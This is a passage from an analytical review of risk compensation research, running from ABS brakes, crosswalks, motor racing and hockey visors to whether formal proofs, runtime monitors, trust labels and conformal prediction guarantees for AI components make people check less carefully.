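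Later accounts of the accident results differ. Pfafferott, of Germany's federal road institute BASt, writes that drivers with ABS had "rather more" accidents than drivers with ordinary brakes who covered the same distance in similar conditions. Evans writes that some kinds of crash became more common and others less common, with no net change. Both descriptions would fit a small excess that could be due to chance, but not the reduction in crashes expected from the test-track results.

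Evans adds that the additional crashes were less severe than the ones ABS prevented, so he thinks the brakes reduced total harm, though by less than engineers had expected. f is therefore about −1 for the number of crashes but above −1 for harm. Random assignment makes the trial unusually strong evidence, because drivers who like speed could not choose ABS. But the drivers knew which brakes they had, so we cannot tell from the trial whether they responded to how the brakes felt or to what they had heard about them.

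American crash records provide similar evidence. According to NHTSA, the road-safety agency, several analyses found that cars with ABS had more single-vehicle crashes, which almost completely offset the brakes' benefit in other crashes. Some researchers attributed this to faster driving, but drivers might also have misused the brakes. Many had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which is wrong with ABS.

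A British survey by TRL, a transport research laboratory, gives some support to the second explanation. Among people with ABS, those who knew more about it reported fewer accidents, and the best informed reported about as many as people without it. If knowing about the brakes mainly encouraged drivers to take risks, we would expect the best informed to report the most accidents. But the survey relied on drivers' own reports, and drivers who learn about their brakes may be more careful in other ways.

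The most direct comparison between ABS and airbags comes from a study of 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. Researchers filmed the taxis and measured their speeds, following distances and position in the lane, then questioned the drivers at the airport about themselves and their cars. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead at significantly shorter time gaps than taxis without it. Their speeds did not differ, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed.

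Vrolix cites this study as evidence that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for ones that reduce injuries. She also cites Harless and Hoffer, who in 2003 found stronger signs of compensation for studded snow tires and for weather and light conditions than for equipment that protects people in a crash.

These comparisons support the effect condition, but they don't isolate the influence of what drivers feel. Unlike the Munich drivers, the Oslo drivers were not assigned their cars at random. ABS and airbags also differ in more than how noticeable they are, since an airbag helps only in a crash, which drivers still want to avoid. And drivers don't feel ABS working on most trips, because it activates only when a wheel is about to lock. A taxi driver who follows closely on an ordinary day is probably relying on a belief about the brakes, formed from a few hard stops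 or from what other people have said.

Electronic stability control is a counterexample. It also prevents accidents, by braking individual wheels to keep the car from skidding, and drivers can sometimes feel it work. Yet it appears to have reduced almost every type of crash except those involving pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Either drivers compensate less for it, or it prevents enough crashes to hide their compensation.

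Evans and Herman's crossing experiment comes closer to isolating what drivers feel. Before each series of crossings, the seven drivers made several standing starts, so they felt what the car could do just before they had to judge a gap. They also alternated between strong and weak acceleration, so the same people experienced both. The drivers used up 0.37 of the 0.50 seconds they gained from better acceleration, and they did so quickly, which fits the effect condition. But no group received the stronger acceleration without the practice starts, so the experiment can't show how much of the response depended on feeling it.

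Evans also compares old and new cars, whose brakes and tires are usually in different condition. At two sets of traffic lights, drivers of newer cars braked harder if they stopped and were more likely to enter the intersection after the light had turned red. Kahane found that a seven-year-old car in a crash was about 30 percent less likely than a new one to have been hit from behind. This may be because drivers of older cars leave themselves more room to stop, but drivers of new and old cars also differ in many other ways.

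Drivers may even respond to crash protection if they can sense it all the time. Evans reports that a driver is 2.35 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed when two small cars collide as when two large cars do. But relative to the number of cars on the road, and after correcting for drivers' ages, collisions between small cars caused 30 percent fewer injuries and deaths than collisions between large cars. Small cars must therefore have collided with one another only about 30 percent as often as large cars did (0.70 / 2.35 = 0.30).

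Evans interprets this as a response to the car's size. A small car shakes on rough roads and looks tiny next to a truck, which constantly reminds its driver that they are vulnerable, while an airbag gives no such reminders. But people may also drive small cars less, or on slower roads, and cautious people may prefer them. Drivers weren't randomly assigned to cars, so the figures can't separate these explanations.

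### When people feel safer than they are

A measure can change how safe drivers feel by more or less than it protects them. In Klebelsberg's theory, roads become more dangerous when subjective safety, the safety people feel, rises more than objective safety.

In these terms, a hidden beam in a car door raises only objective safety. The Norwegian ice-driving course may have done nearly the opposite, if it gave young men more confidence than skill. Klebelsberg's theory is hard to apply in practice because judging whether one kind of safety has "kept up" with the other requires a common scale. Researchers can measure a fall in crashes as a percentage, but they can't compare that percentage with a driver's report of feeling "much safer". They can get around this by asking people to estimate the probability of harm, as Aranguren and colleagues did with masks.

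The best-known example of false security comes from a study of painted crosswalks by Herms (1972), which Evans describes. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 marked crosswalks, killing 18, and 31 in 400 unmarked ones, killing 3. Far more people used the marked crosswalks, but even relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many in the marked ones.

Evans infers that the paint made pedestrians feel protected although approaching drivers were no more careful. If so, subjective safety rose without any real increase in protection. The feedback parameter handles this case as badly as it handles pedestrians after a belt law, because paint alone may have no engineering effect. Evans's classification of crosswalks as f below −1 is valid only if the paint would have helped a little had nobody changed their behavior.

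But collision counts can't confirm what pedestrians felt. People who cross at the painted lines may differ from those who don't. For example, children and elderly people, who are less able to get out of the way of a car, may prefer marked crosswalks. Cities may also paint lines where crossing is already difficult. Adjusting for the number of people crossing removes neither problem. In each kind of crosswalk, about 10 percent of the people hit by drivers died, so there is no sign that cars hit people harder where there was paint. This comparison is very rough, however, because only three people died in the unmarked crosswalks.

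To test Evans's explanation, researchers would have to paint crosswalks at randomly chosen sites and observe whether pedestrians look less carefully and drivers slow down. If pedestrians look just as carefully as before, a false sense of security is probably not the cause. The double collision rate is therefore good reason to doubt that paint is enough to protect pedestrians, but it is weaker evidence that a false sense of security endangered them.

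People can also feel that danger has increased more than it has. Evans reports that the risk of serious injury and death falls as roads become more slippery, and that death rates are lower in winter than in summer, although the number of crashes may rise. Drivers can see snow and feel the tires slide, and they apparently slow down enough to make their crashes less deadly, much as Swedes did when they feared the switch to driving on the right. Some drivers may also stay at home in bad weather.

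In all these cases, researchers inferred feelings from behavior or from crashes. Where researchers asked people directly, the results are mixed. In the mask experiments, people came closer the more a mask lowered their estimate of the risk, as the effect condition predicts. Some iPrEx participants felt much safer but did not change their behavior. This is compatible with the condition, because feeling safer is not supposed to be enough to change behavior.

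Janssen's new belt wearers are harder to explain. They followed other cars more closely, even though a belt doesn't let a driver stop sooner or steer better on the motorway. At the first session, they reported feeling somewhat safer with the belt only during the tasks on the closed road, and over the following year they reported feeling no safer than the drivers without belts. If neither their abilities nor their sense of safety had changed, this is an exception to Hedlund's second rule. But a question after the drive may have missed a feeling too slight or too habitual to report. The effect condition is therefore better supported for changes in what people can do, where the evidence comes from brakes and acceleration, than for changes in how safe they feel.

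## Do people adapt only when they gain by it and are free to?

Hedlund's other two conditions are that people have a reason to take more risk (motivation) and the freedom to take it (control). The ideal test would give everyone the same protection and vary only their pay, or only the rules they work under. Few researchers have managed this. Most have looked for adaptation where the reward for risk is obvious.

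### Racing drivers

A driver in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, can gain a place by squeezing into a narrow gap and lose one by holding back. Races are also easier to compare than ordinary traffic. The economist Russell Sobel explains in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he could follow the same drivers on the same tracks, in the same weather, as their cars became safer.

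*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) reports strong support for offsetting behavior. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), Sobel and Nesbit used NASCAR race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, though injuries still fell. Five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, also had more accidents as the cars improved, so bolder newcomers can't be the whole explanation.

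Their data end before NASCAR made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory, as Ross points out in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). Pope and Tollison studied that change, which is easier to date than decades of gradual improvement, in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010). They found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. But serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, according to a passage from their study quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. A third study, by Andrew Maness, covers 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimates that recklessness rises by up to 3.8 percent for every 10 percent gain in safety, according to *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014).

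These figures can be converted to Evans's scale if we assume that a 10 percent gain makes a driver 10 percent less likely to be hurt in a crash, and that crashes rise in proportion to recklessness. Injuries then fall by 8.2 percent on Sobel and Nesbit's estimate and by 6.6 percent on Maness's highest one, so f is about −0.2 and −0.3 respectively. Ordinary drivers respond much more strongly to a sharp bend, so a strong motive doesn't necessarily produce a large response.

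One reason may be that a racing driver who crashes loses the race and wrecks the car, as well as risking injury. Suppose a driver rates the total harm of a crash as 10, with 8 for the lost race and wrecked car and 2 for the risk of injury. A restraint that halves the risk of injury lowers the total only to 9. For a driver who rates the lost race and wrecked car as 2 and the risk of injury as 8, the same restraint lowers the total to 6, which leaves much less reason to drive carefully.

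That could explain a larger response in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is an f of about −1. The estimated response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance of dying in a crash. This fits poorly with Elvik's expectation that people adapt mainly to measures that prevent accidents.

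Chong and Restrepo (2017), in *Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior*, object that both published NASCAR studies rely on imperfect measures of risk-taking and can't account for trends in racing accidents. For example, if the cars became more evenly matched, they would have run closer together and crashed more often even if nobody felt safer. The studies also show adaptation only among drivers with a strong motive, without the comparison to drivers with little to win that Hedlund's rule calls for. Comparing races with practice laps would be a better test, since the same people drive the same cars with less at stake.

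### Roofers near the edge

*Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (Mohammadhasanzadeh, 2020) identifies getting more work done as the likely motive for adapting. Participants laid shingles on a real section of roof, sloped at 27 degrees, inside a projected scene with wind, noise and virtual falls. They worked under three conditions, in varying order: with no protection, with a fall-arrest system to catch them, and with the same system plus a guardrail. The dissertation calls them roofers, but according to RoofersCoffeeShop's *Cognitive Bias in Construction* they were students with some construction experience.

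Sensors tracked where participants stood and how they moved. With protection, they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time exposed to a fall. Standing close to an edge with a guardrail isn't necessarily dangerous, but they also had more near misses. The response was stronger with the guardrail, as Elvik's distinction between preventing accidents and reducing injuries would predict. But participants with the guardrail always had the fall-arrest system too, so they may have been responding to the amount of equipment.

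Mohammadhasanzadeh suggests that lower perceived risk and the desire to be more productive together led people to take chances. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023), describing the same research, also describe people as balancing risks against perceived benefits. This is plausible, but the experiment compared levels of protection, not levels of reward. Mohammadhasanzadeh also concludes that risk compensation can cancel the productivity benefit of safety equipment, which is odd if people took the extra risk to get more done. They may have wanted a more comfortable position, or found the task more fun. Since nobody could really fall, even a weak motive might have been enough.

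### Paying people to avoid accidents

In Janssen's laboratory experiments, which Levelt also reviews, participants whose simulated roads became safer eventually sped up until their hourly accident loss returned to its old level. Other groups faced the same danger throughout but were given different financial terms, to change their motive.

In the first experiment, one group could earn 750 guilders for every month without an accident. Janssen expected this to halve their accident loss per hour, but it fell by only 11 percent. In the second experiment, rewards cut the loss by 40 percent at first, and the reduction then shrank to 20 to 25 percent over about 75 months and stayed there. The details of the reward mattered:

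| Form of reward | Reduction in accident loss per hour |
|---|---|
| Paid for each accident-free month | Just over 10 percent |
| Paid for six or twelve accident-free months | About 30 percent |
| Certain payment to a group of six | Almost 40 percent |
| Lottery ticket for a group of six | About 10 percent |
| Payment or lottery ticket for an individual | About 25 percent |

Another group learned that each hour on the road would now cost them half as much, so they had less reason to hurry. Their accident loss per hour fell by half, but only in the last 50 of 200 months. Levelt can't explain why such a simple calculation took them so long.

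Halving the danger made no lasting difference to the hourly loss, but halving the cost of time halved it. People who minimize their total cost would behave this way, because in the earlier formula for the cost per kilometer, a/v + cvⁿ, the hourly accident loss at the cheapest speed depends on the cost of time a but not on the danger c. Wilde would predict the same result, since cheaper time lowers target risk. Under either explanation, this is the best evidence that motives affect how much risk people take.

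It doesn't show that a weaker motive reduces compensation. No group received both a reward and a safer road, so the experiments can't answer that directly. The same calculation suggests that the response would survive. The cheapest speed is

v = (a/(nc))^(1/(n+1))

and halving c multiplies it by 2^(1/(n+1)), whatever the value of a. In Janssen's task, the chance of an accident rose with the cube of speed and the damage with its square, so n is roughly 5 and people should drive about 12 percent faster on the safer road. That holds whether their time is expensive or cheap. Cheap time makes them slower to begin with, but they speed up in the same proportion.

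A reward for avoiding accidents works much the same way, because a person who has an accident now also loses the bonus. People settle at a lower level of risk, but they still have a reason to speed up when the road improves. In this model, that reason disappears only when saving time is worth nothing to them. This fits Hedlund's rule that people without a motive won't compensate, but it counts against treating motivation as a score from 0 to 10 on which a lower number means less compensation.

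Outside the laboratory, rewards have had mixed results. In his road trial, Janssen offered half of the habitual seat belt wearers 800 guilders if they went a year without causing an accident. They drove a little more smoothly than the others for a while, but the difference was gone by the last visit. Levelt thinks they may already have been too careful for a reward to change much.

Wilde reports far larger effects from incentive plans at two American mines. Over 11 and 12 years, days lost to accidents fell to about 11 percent of their original level at one mine and 2 percent at the other. But such plans can encourage miners to leave injuries unreported or return to work too early, and the mines may have become safer for other reasons over such a long time.

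### Rougher play in protective gear

The usual evidence for Hedlund's example of control is weak. In that example, play got rougher and rules got stricter after ice hockey and American football players began wearing protective gear. Peter McGraw's *Moral Hazards and Women's Lacrosse* quotes a press report that body checks in professional hockey became "considerably more vicious" as players adopted helmets. Sabelli, in *No Increased Risk-taking with Hockey Helmets*, calls the idea a myth and asks why gloves and shin guards didn't have the same effect. Sabelli chaired a committee on hockey equipment standards, so he had a stake in the answer.

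Chong and Restrepo have better data, on the plastic visors that protect hockey players' eyes and faces. From 2001 to 2006, players in the National Hockey League (NHL) could choose whether to wear a visor, while European, minor and junior leagues required one. Of 833 NHL players, 268 chose to wear a visor and 565 never did. Chong and Restrepo compared each group's penalty minutes in the NHL and in the other leagues. Both groups received more penalties in the other leagues, but the increase was larger among players who wore a visor only because those leagues required it.

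A compulsory visor added an estimated 0.19 penalty minutes per game, about 17 percent of the average, after allowing for differences between players, leagues and seasons. In 2004, a pay dispute canceled the NHL season, and many players moved to leagues with compulsory visors. Among 236 of these players, the estimated effect was 0.44 minutes, and the gap between the two groups closed again when the players returned to the NHL.

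Because the same players switched between the two rules, this is much stronger evidence than memories of a rougher game. But it doesn't show that they felt safer. Players complain that sweat and dirt on a visor block their view, and a player who sees less well may trip or hit opponents by accident. Chong and Restrepo find that visors slightly reduced scoring, though this result isn't very robust. They also describe a macho culture in which playing without a visor shows courage. Players required to wear one might fight to show courage instead.

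Not all padding makes players hit harder. In an experiment by Virani, participants struck a dummy's head with their shoulders as hard as they felt comfortable doing. Adding 2 cm of foam to the shoulder pad reduced the head's peak acceleration by about a quarter, and participants did not hit significantly faster.

The visor data also allow a rough test of control, because some leagues tolerate more violence than others. If strict rules prevent compensation, visors should have a smaller effect in strict leagues. Chong and Restrepo found about the same effect in European leagues as in Canada's more violent major-junior leagues. They also tested directly whether stricter penalties changed the behavior of players who wore visors only when required to, and found a small difference that was not statistically significant.

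This is some evidence against the idea that stricter rules reduce adaptation, but penalty minutes are a poor measure for comparing leagues, because a strict referee punishes fouls that a lenient one ignores. The same number of extra penalty minutes could therefore mean less extra violence in a strict league than in a lenient one.

Hockey's stricter rules show that officials believed rules could restrain players, but not that the rules worked. NASCAR officials loosened their rules instead. In ABC News' *The New NASCAR*, a spokesman said the new rules let drivers be more aggressive because the cars and barriers had become safer. NASCAR also had a commercial reason to loosen the rules. *The demand for aggressive behavior in american stock car racing* (2011) finds that aggressive driving is a very important determinant of the television audience. People who control others' behavior can therefore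 adapt to a safety measure too, by relaxing rules that were strict before it.

### Speeding tickets in Israel

Ordinary drivers usually gain time by speeding and risk only an occasional ticket. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig, Rubin and Steren examine whether drivers speed more in cars with warning systems. They combined Israeli records of speeding tickets in 2018 with data on 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. The three systems they studied warn drivers who drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian or cyclist.

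Vertlib and colleagues allowed for the number of cars of each model, the distance driven and the type of car. Their estimates imply that models with one of these systems received 11 to 14 percent more speeding tickets. They then used parking tickets to identify models whose drivers tend to break rules, and found that the systems were linked to more speeding only among models with parking tickets.

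This result cannot separate the effect of the systems from the kind of driver who buys them. People who like fast driving may choose newer and more powerful cars, which are also more likely to have warning systems. Sorting cars into sports, luxury, family and other types removes only part of this difference. Vertlib and colleagues mention a similar dispute over airbags. One study found that people in cars with airbags drove more aggressively, and a later one attributed this to the kind of people who chose airbags.

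Using parking tickets doesn't solve the problem, because the data describe car models rather than individual drivers. One owner of a model may park illegally while another speeds. Popular models also collect more tickets of both kinds because more of them are on the road. This probably explains much of the 0.91 correlation between parking and speeding tickets, since the study counts tickets per model rather than per car. The later analysis adjusts for the number of cars, but a model with many parking tickets may still be popular rather than driven by people who often break rules.

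Researchers would have to follow the same drivers before and after they got a system, or switch the warnings on at random, to isolate the effect of the systems. We can also learn little about control from the Israeli data, since all the tickets come from a single year in which enforcement was the same for everyone.

### Removing the motive or the freedom

Suppose a delivery company pays its drivers per parcel and limits its vans to 90 km/h. It then fits better brakes. The drivers can't go faster on the motorway, but they still earn more by saving time, so they may follow other vehicles more closely or brake later at junctions. If the company paid by the hour instead, they would gain much less by doing either. They might still drive less attentively, because staying attentive is tiring however they are paid.

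Removing people's freedom to adapt therefore works immediately, but only on the restricted behavior. Removing a motive affects every behavior that serves that motive, but other motives remain, and people may respond slowly, as Janssen's participants did. When one behavior is limited, people adapt through another only if it offers some of the same benefit. For example, drivers who speed to save time can also save time by following closely, but drivers who speed for enjoyment may not enjoy following closely.

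NASCAR offers a possible example. In 1987, Bobby Allison's car left the ground at about 210 mph at Talladega and nearly landed in a packed grandstand. At its two fastest tracks, NASCAR then required plates that restrict airflow to the engine, as O'Roark recounts in *Safety at the racetrack*. Qualifying speeds, which had regularly exceeded 200 mph, averaged just under 187 by 2000. Many drivers complained that the plates made racing more dangerous for them, and blamed the plates for a crash that eliminated 16 of 43 cars in October 2001.

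Drivers who could no longer win by going faster may have taken more chances when passing, which would be adaptation. But cars with equally restricted engines may also stay closer together, so one driver's mistake can wreck more of them even if everyone drives as before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to watch how drivers pass as well as count wrecked cars.

People can also adapt by doing more of an activity. Vertlib and colleagues cite a study in which older drivers drove many more hours, and covered more distance, after getting a collision warning system. A speed limit would not reduce this extra driving, which may be a benefit if the system lets people travel who would otherwise stay at home.

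To catch such shifts, Levelt suggests judging a safety measure by its effect on accidents, which reflect every kind of behavior, or observing as many behaviors as possible. But accidents are rare, and nobody knows exactly how much danger a behavior such as following closely adds.

Of the experiments covered so far, Jackson's driving simulator study came closest to varying motive and freedom separately, by using two accident penalties and two speed limits. But Jackson didn't also make the car or the road safer, so the study can't show whether changing the penalty or the speed limit reduces the response to a safety measure.

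The claim that people adapt only when they are free to is partly true by definition, because they can't do what a machine prevents. It is much less certain that rules people can break also limit adaptation, and the visor study gives little sign that they do. There is good evidence that people take less risk when they gain less by it, but hardly any that they leave their behavior unchanged after a safety measure when they would gain nothing by changing it.

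The roofing experiment could test both conditions with a few changes. Some participants would earn money for each shingle and others a fixed sum, and some would wear a rope that stopped them a meter short of the edge. Each would work with and without a guardrail. If motivation is necessary, people on fixed pay should work at the same distance from the edge in both cases. People on the short rope couldn't move closer to the edge than the rope allowed, so the researchers would check whether they became careless about their footing instead.

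## Do people notice a safety certificate for an AI component, and does it make them feel safer?

A driver can feel new brakes on the first trip, but proving something about an AI component changes only what people know about it, unless engineers changed its design to make the proof possible. So the proof can meet Hedlund's effect condition only by making people feel safer. The road studies gave stronger evidence that drivers respond to what a car can do, such as stop or accelerate faster, than that they respond to feeling safer. A runtime monitor, by contrast, blocks forbidden actions as they come up, so people can watch it change what the system does.

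### Who comes across the certificate

How much people know about a proof depends on their role. The developers of the warehouse robot's speed controller wrote the specification and know that the proof assumes people walk at 1.6 m/s or less. The integrator that builds the controller into a robot may have chosen it over a cheaper one because of the proof, and may plan to leave out a second sensor for the same reason. For that firm, both visibility and effect are high. A shift supervisor might hear about the proof in training or might never hear about it. Private end users, such as the customers of an investment app, will rarely see the technical files of the components inside it.

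Under Hedlund's first rule, people who have never heard of the proof won't respond to it. Like Janssen's uninformed participants, a supervisor might still relax after seeing that the robots no longer fail every week. But the supervisor would be responding to the robots' improved performance, and would do so even if nobody had proved anything. If failures were already so rare that only a proof could rule them out, the supervisor wouldn't notice a change.

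The table applies the two conditions to each group and each form of certificate. The scores are judgments rather than measurements.

| Visibility / effect | Proof in technical files | Published certificate or mark | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| End users | Low / low | Medium / small and uncertain | High if it acts often or shows its status / uncertain |
| Operators | Low / low, unless training covers it | Medium / uncertain | High if it acts often / probably high |
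| Integrators | High / probably high | High / probably high | High / probably high |
| Developers | High / medium | High / medium | High / medium |

Developers get a lower score for effect than integrators because they know best what the proof leaves out.

### What people learn from a monitor

Warehouse workers see the robot's monitor act every day, and can even test it by stepping nearer. Other monitors rarely do anything people can see. Suppose an AI agent prepares payments for an office, and a monitor blocks any payment above an approved limit. An operator reviews 200 payments a day, and the agent exceeds the limit once in 10,000 payments. The monitor then blocks a payment about once every 50 working days, and the operator has a 37 percent chance of seeing no block in the first 50. A quiet period like this is some evidence that the agent stays within the limit, but not that it pays the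 right accounts, which the monitor doesn't check. An operator who knows only that the system has a monitor could easily relax about both excessive payments and wrong accounts.

When the monitor blocks one of the agent's actions, the operator may conclude either that the agent makes mistakes and needs more checking, or that the monitor catches the mistakes and less checking is enough.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) found signs of both reactions in *Safety Nudges*. They gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a second AI model audited every reply. The extension hid the results for the first week. In the second, it put a small label under each reply, either a green "No issues detected" or a yellow or red count of problems. The audit gave far weaker assurance than a proof would. In a validation test, the auditor agreed with a human annotator 75 percent of the time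 on whether a conversation contained a problem.

The auditor flagged about 44 percent of replies, and participants' average rating of how often chatbots are correct fell slightly, from 4.07 to 3.87 on a five-point scale. Yet they reported doing less of all five kinds of checking in the survey, such as verifying information elsewhere. Only the drop in looking for alternative viewpoints was statistically significant. Thirteen participants later described the tool as a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged".

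The study also used chat logs to measure behavior. After flagged replies, users challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for sources 10.8 percent of the time when they could see the warning and 8.7 percent when they couldn't. The difference was not significant across participants. This comparison also leaves out replies with green labels, which is where risk compensation would appear. And because the study had no control group, people might have checked less in the second week anyway. The study makes it plausible that a monitor that gives no warning falsely reassures people, but it didn't measure that effect.

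In *The Mirage of Safety*, Abouzahra (2026) calls this kind of reaction the "AI Guard-Down Effect", in which people treat an AI's interpretation as a safety signal and stop checking for themselves. Abouzahra has designed experiments to test the idea but reports no results.

### Labels and seals

Most research on certificates for AI has asked members of the public how much they trust a system with a label. In an early example, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Participants chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about an existing label for digital services, and then rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67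 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

These are statements about imagined systems, and nobody had to rely on an AI's answer. Participants also answered the same question before and after seeing the label, so they could guess how it was supposed to change their answer. But the design compares the same people before and after a change, as Geller recommended for tests of risk compensation.

Other studies found less of an effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that trust seals for AI generally did not affect participants' trust, although trust did rise among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification, but seals for verification were the ones they understood least.

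A seal may make some people feel less safe. *Why So Skeptical?*, a 757-person online experiment on website seals, found that consumers who were skeptical of a seal trusted the provider less and felt less protected.

Calling AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" seems to make little difference to people's practical judgments. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three scenarios involving AI in cars. The two groups' judgments did not differ significantly, but people who read the "trustworthy" version expected the technology to be easier to use and were more inclined to see it as benevolent, which no certificate can establish.

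On this evidence, a label can raise the trust people report, but not reliably. We can't tell from any of these results whether people check an AI's work less when it has a label.

### An investment adviser with a proof

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of risk-taking with a formally verified AI. In the study, 520 people recruited online in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest for them. The rest would go into an account where it would lose value to inflation.

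Each participant got one of four advisers. Three were the same AI, presented with either no information about its quality, a certificate from TÜV (an inspection body that Germans know from car checks), or a formal proof that it worked correctly. The fourth was a human adviser with a certificate.

| | AI, no information | AI with certificate | AI with proof | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
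| Confidence in understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,700 | €54,500 | €56,000 | €59,700 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

People's trust and the amount of money they invested did not differ significantly among the three AI advisers. The proof made people more confident that they understood the adviser, although the description barely explained what formal verification is.

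The higher median is weaker evidence than Tausch and colleagues suggest. They see it as a strong hint that a proof affects behavior even when it doesn't affect stated trust, but many participants chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different answers can move the median a long way. The averages are only about €4,300 apart, while individual investments typically varied by about €31,000. With groups of around 130, the data are consistent with a proof lowering the average investment by as much as €3,000 or raising it by as much as €12,000. Researchers would need about 800 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of €4,300.

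Even a clear increase in investment would be hard to interpret. In an example from Tausch and colleagues, a verifier could prove that such an adviser always gives risk-averse customers a low-risk portfolio, whatever else they enter. That guarantee gives customers some reason to invest more, but they might also invest more because they mistakenly think the proof protects them against a falling market. The amount they invest doesn't show which reason they had.

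The participants also had nothing to lose. Nobody appears to have measured whether people take more risk with a formally verified AI component when a mistake would have consequences for them.

The adviser's results did change trust. At the end, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10 percent a year or lost 3 percent a year over five years. Trust was far higher after a gain, by about 1.25 standard deviations, even though the description also mentioned the state of the market. If real users react this way, a run of good results could make them feel much safer than a certificate does, even if the results have nothing to do with what the engineers proved.

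### Guarantees shown with each answer

A mark describes a whole system, but some AI tools can attach a guarantee to every answer. In conformal prediction, the tool gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

Suppose an AI identifies the object in a photo. Engineers run it on thousands of photos for which they know the answer. For each photo, they add up the probabilities the AI gives to its guesses, starting with the most likely, until they reach the correct one. They then find the total that is high enough to include the correct answer for 95 percent of the photos. For a new photo, the tool lists guesses in the same order until their probabilities reach that total. The list may contain one guess for a clear photo of a dog and thirty for a blurred one.

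The 95 percent is an average, and it holds only if new photos resemble the old ones. For example, if five-sixths of the photos are easy and their sets contain the right answer 99 percent of the time, the guarantee still holds even if the sets for the hard photos contain it only 75 percent of the time. A user who expects 95 percent on a hard photo would be badly misled.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested conformal prediction sets on 600 people. Each person labeled 16 photos, either without help or with the AI's best guess, its ten best guesses, or a conformal set built to include the correct label 95 percent of the time. The researchers had distorted 12 of the photos with effects such as blur, snow or frost, so these differed from the photos on which the 95 percent guarantee was based.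 People with conformal sets were less accurate on ordinary photos than those who saw the best guess or the top ten, but more accurate on distorted ones.

This experiment measured both how people used the AI's answers and what they thought of them. When asked how much they would pay for the help if they did the task again, people offered about the same for each kind and, if anything, undervalued the conformal sets, so the guarantee apparently did not impress them much. They also relied too heavily on the AI's predictions even when its stated confidence was misleading, so people can over-rely on an AI without any guarantee. In an earlier study by Babbar and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, participants reported more trust in conformal sets than in single guesses, but the study had only 15 people per group.

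In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found in a randomized trial that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds of set carried the same guarantee, so the guarantee can't explain the difference. More likely, people used the size of the AI's conformal set as a sign of how uncertain its prediction was. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise suggests that the guarantee may matter less to people than other features, such as the information in a set's size. It also warns against drawing general conclusions from a single experiment.

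None of these comparisons isolates the effect of knowing about a guarantee. Researchers could do that by showing everyone the same sets, telling only half the participants about the 95 percent guarantee, and counting how often each group accepts a set that doesn't contain the right answer.

### Does a conditional proof sound like a general promise?

The warehouse robot proof covers one speed rule under a list of assumptions, but someone who sees "formally verified safe" on the casing may think the robot can't hurt anyone. Even specialists use "safety" in different ways. In formal methods, a safety property means only that a specified bad thing never happens, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use the word more broadly.

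People have misread narrower claims than this. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which shoppers expected better products from an online shop when they saw a seal that covered only its business and security practices. When Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about their label, 11 indicated that its definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two said this of "fair user interaction". Some also worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

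The adviser experiment shows how easily a description of a guarantee can leave out its conditions. Participants read that there were formal guarantees for the AI's "correct functioning", which is a much broader claim than a proof that it respects a customer's attitude to risk. They also saw a caveat, but it was about standards and work processes.

The best evidence on wording comes from medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments considered certificates for people whose blood contained antibodies to the virus. Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, asked 1,204 British adults to imagine testing positive for antibodies. They randomly varied whether the description said "immunity" or "antibody", and whether it called the result a "passport", "certificate" or "test". They told all participants that no test is 100 percent effective and that a positive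 result would mean a lower risk of infection.

When the result was described with the word "immunity", 19.1 percent of participants thought they would have no risk of catching the virus, compared with 9.8 percent when the word was "antibody". Calling the result a "certificate" instead of a "test" made no difference, with 15.5 percent seeing no risk in each case. People apparently responded to what the document claimed rather than to its being a certificate. If this carries over to AI, "verified safe" is a riskier phrase than "verified speed limit near people", whether or not it appears on a certificate.

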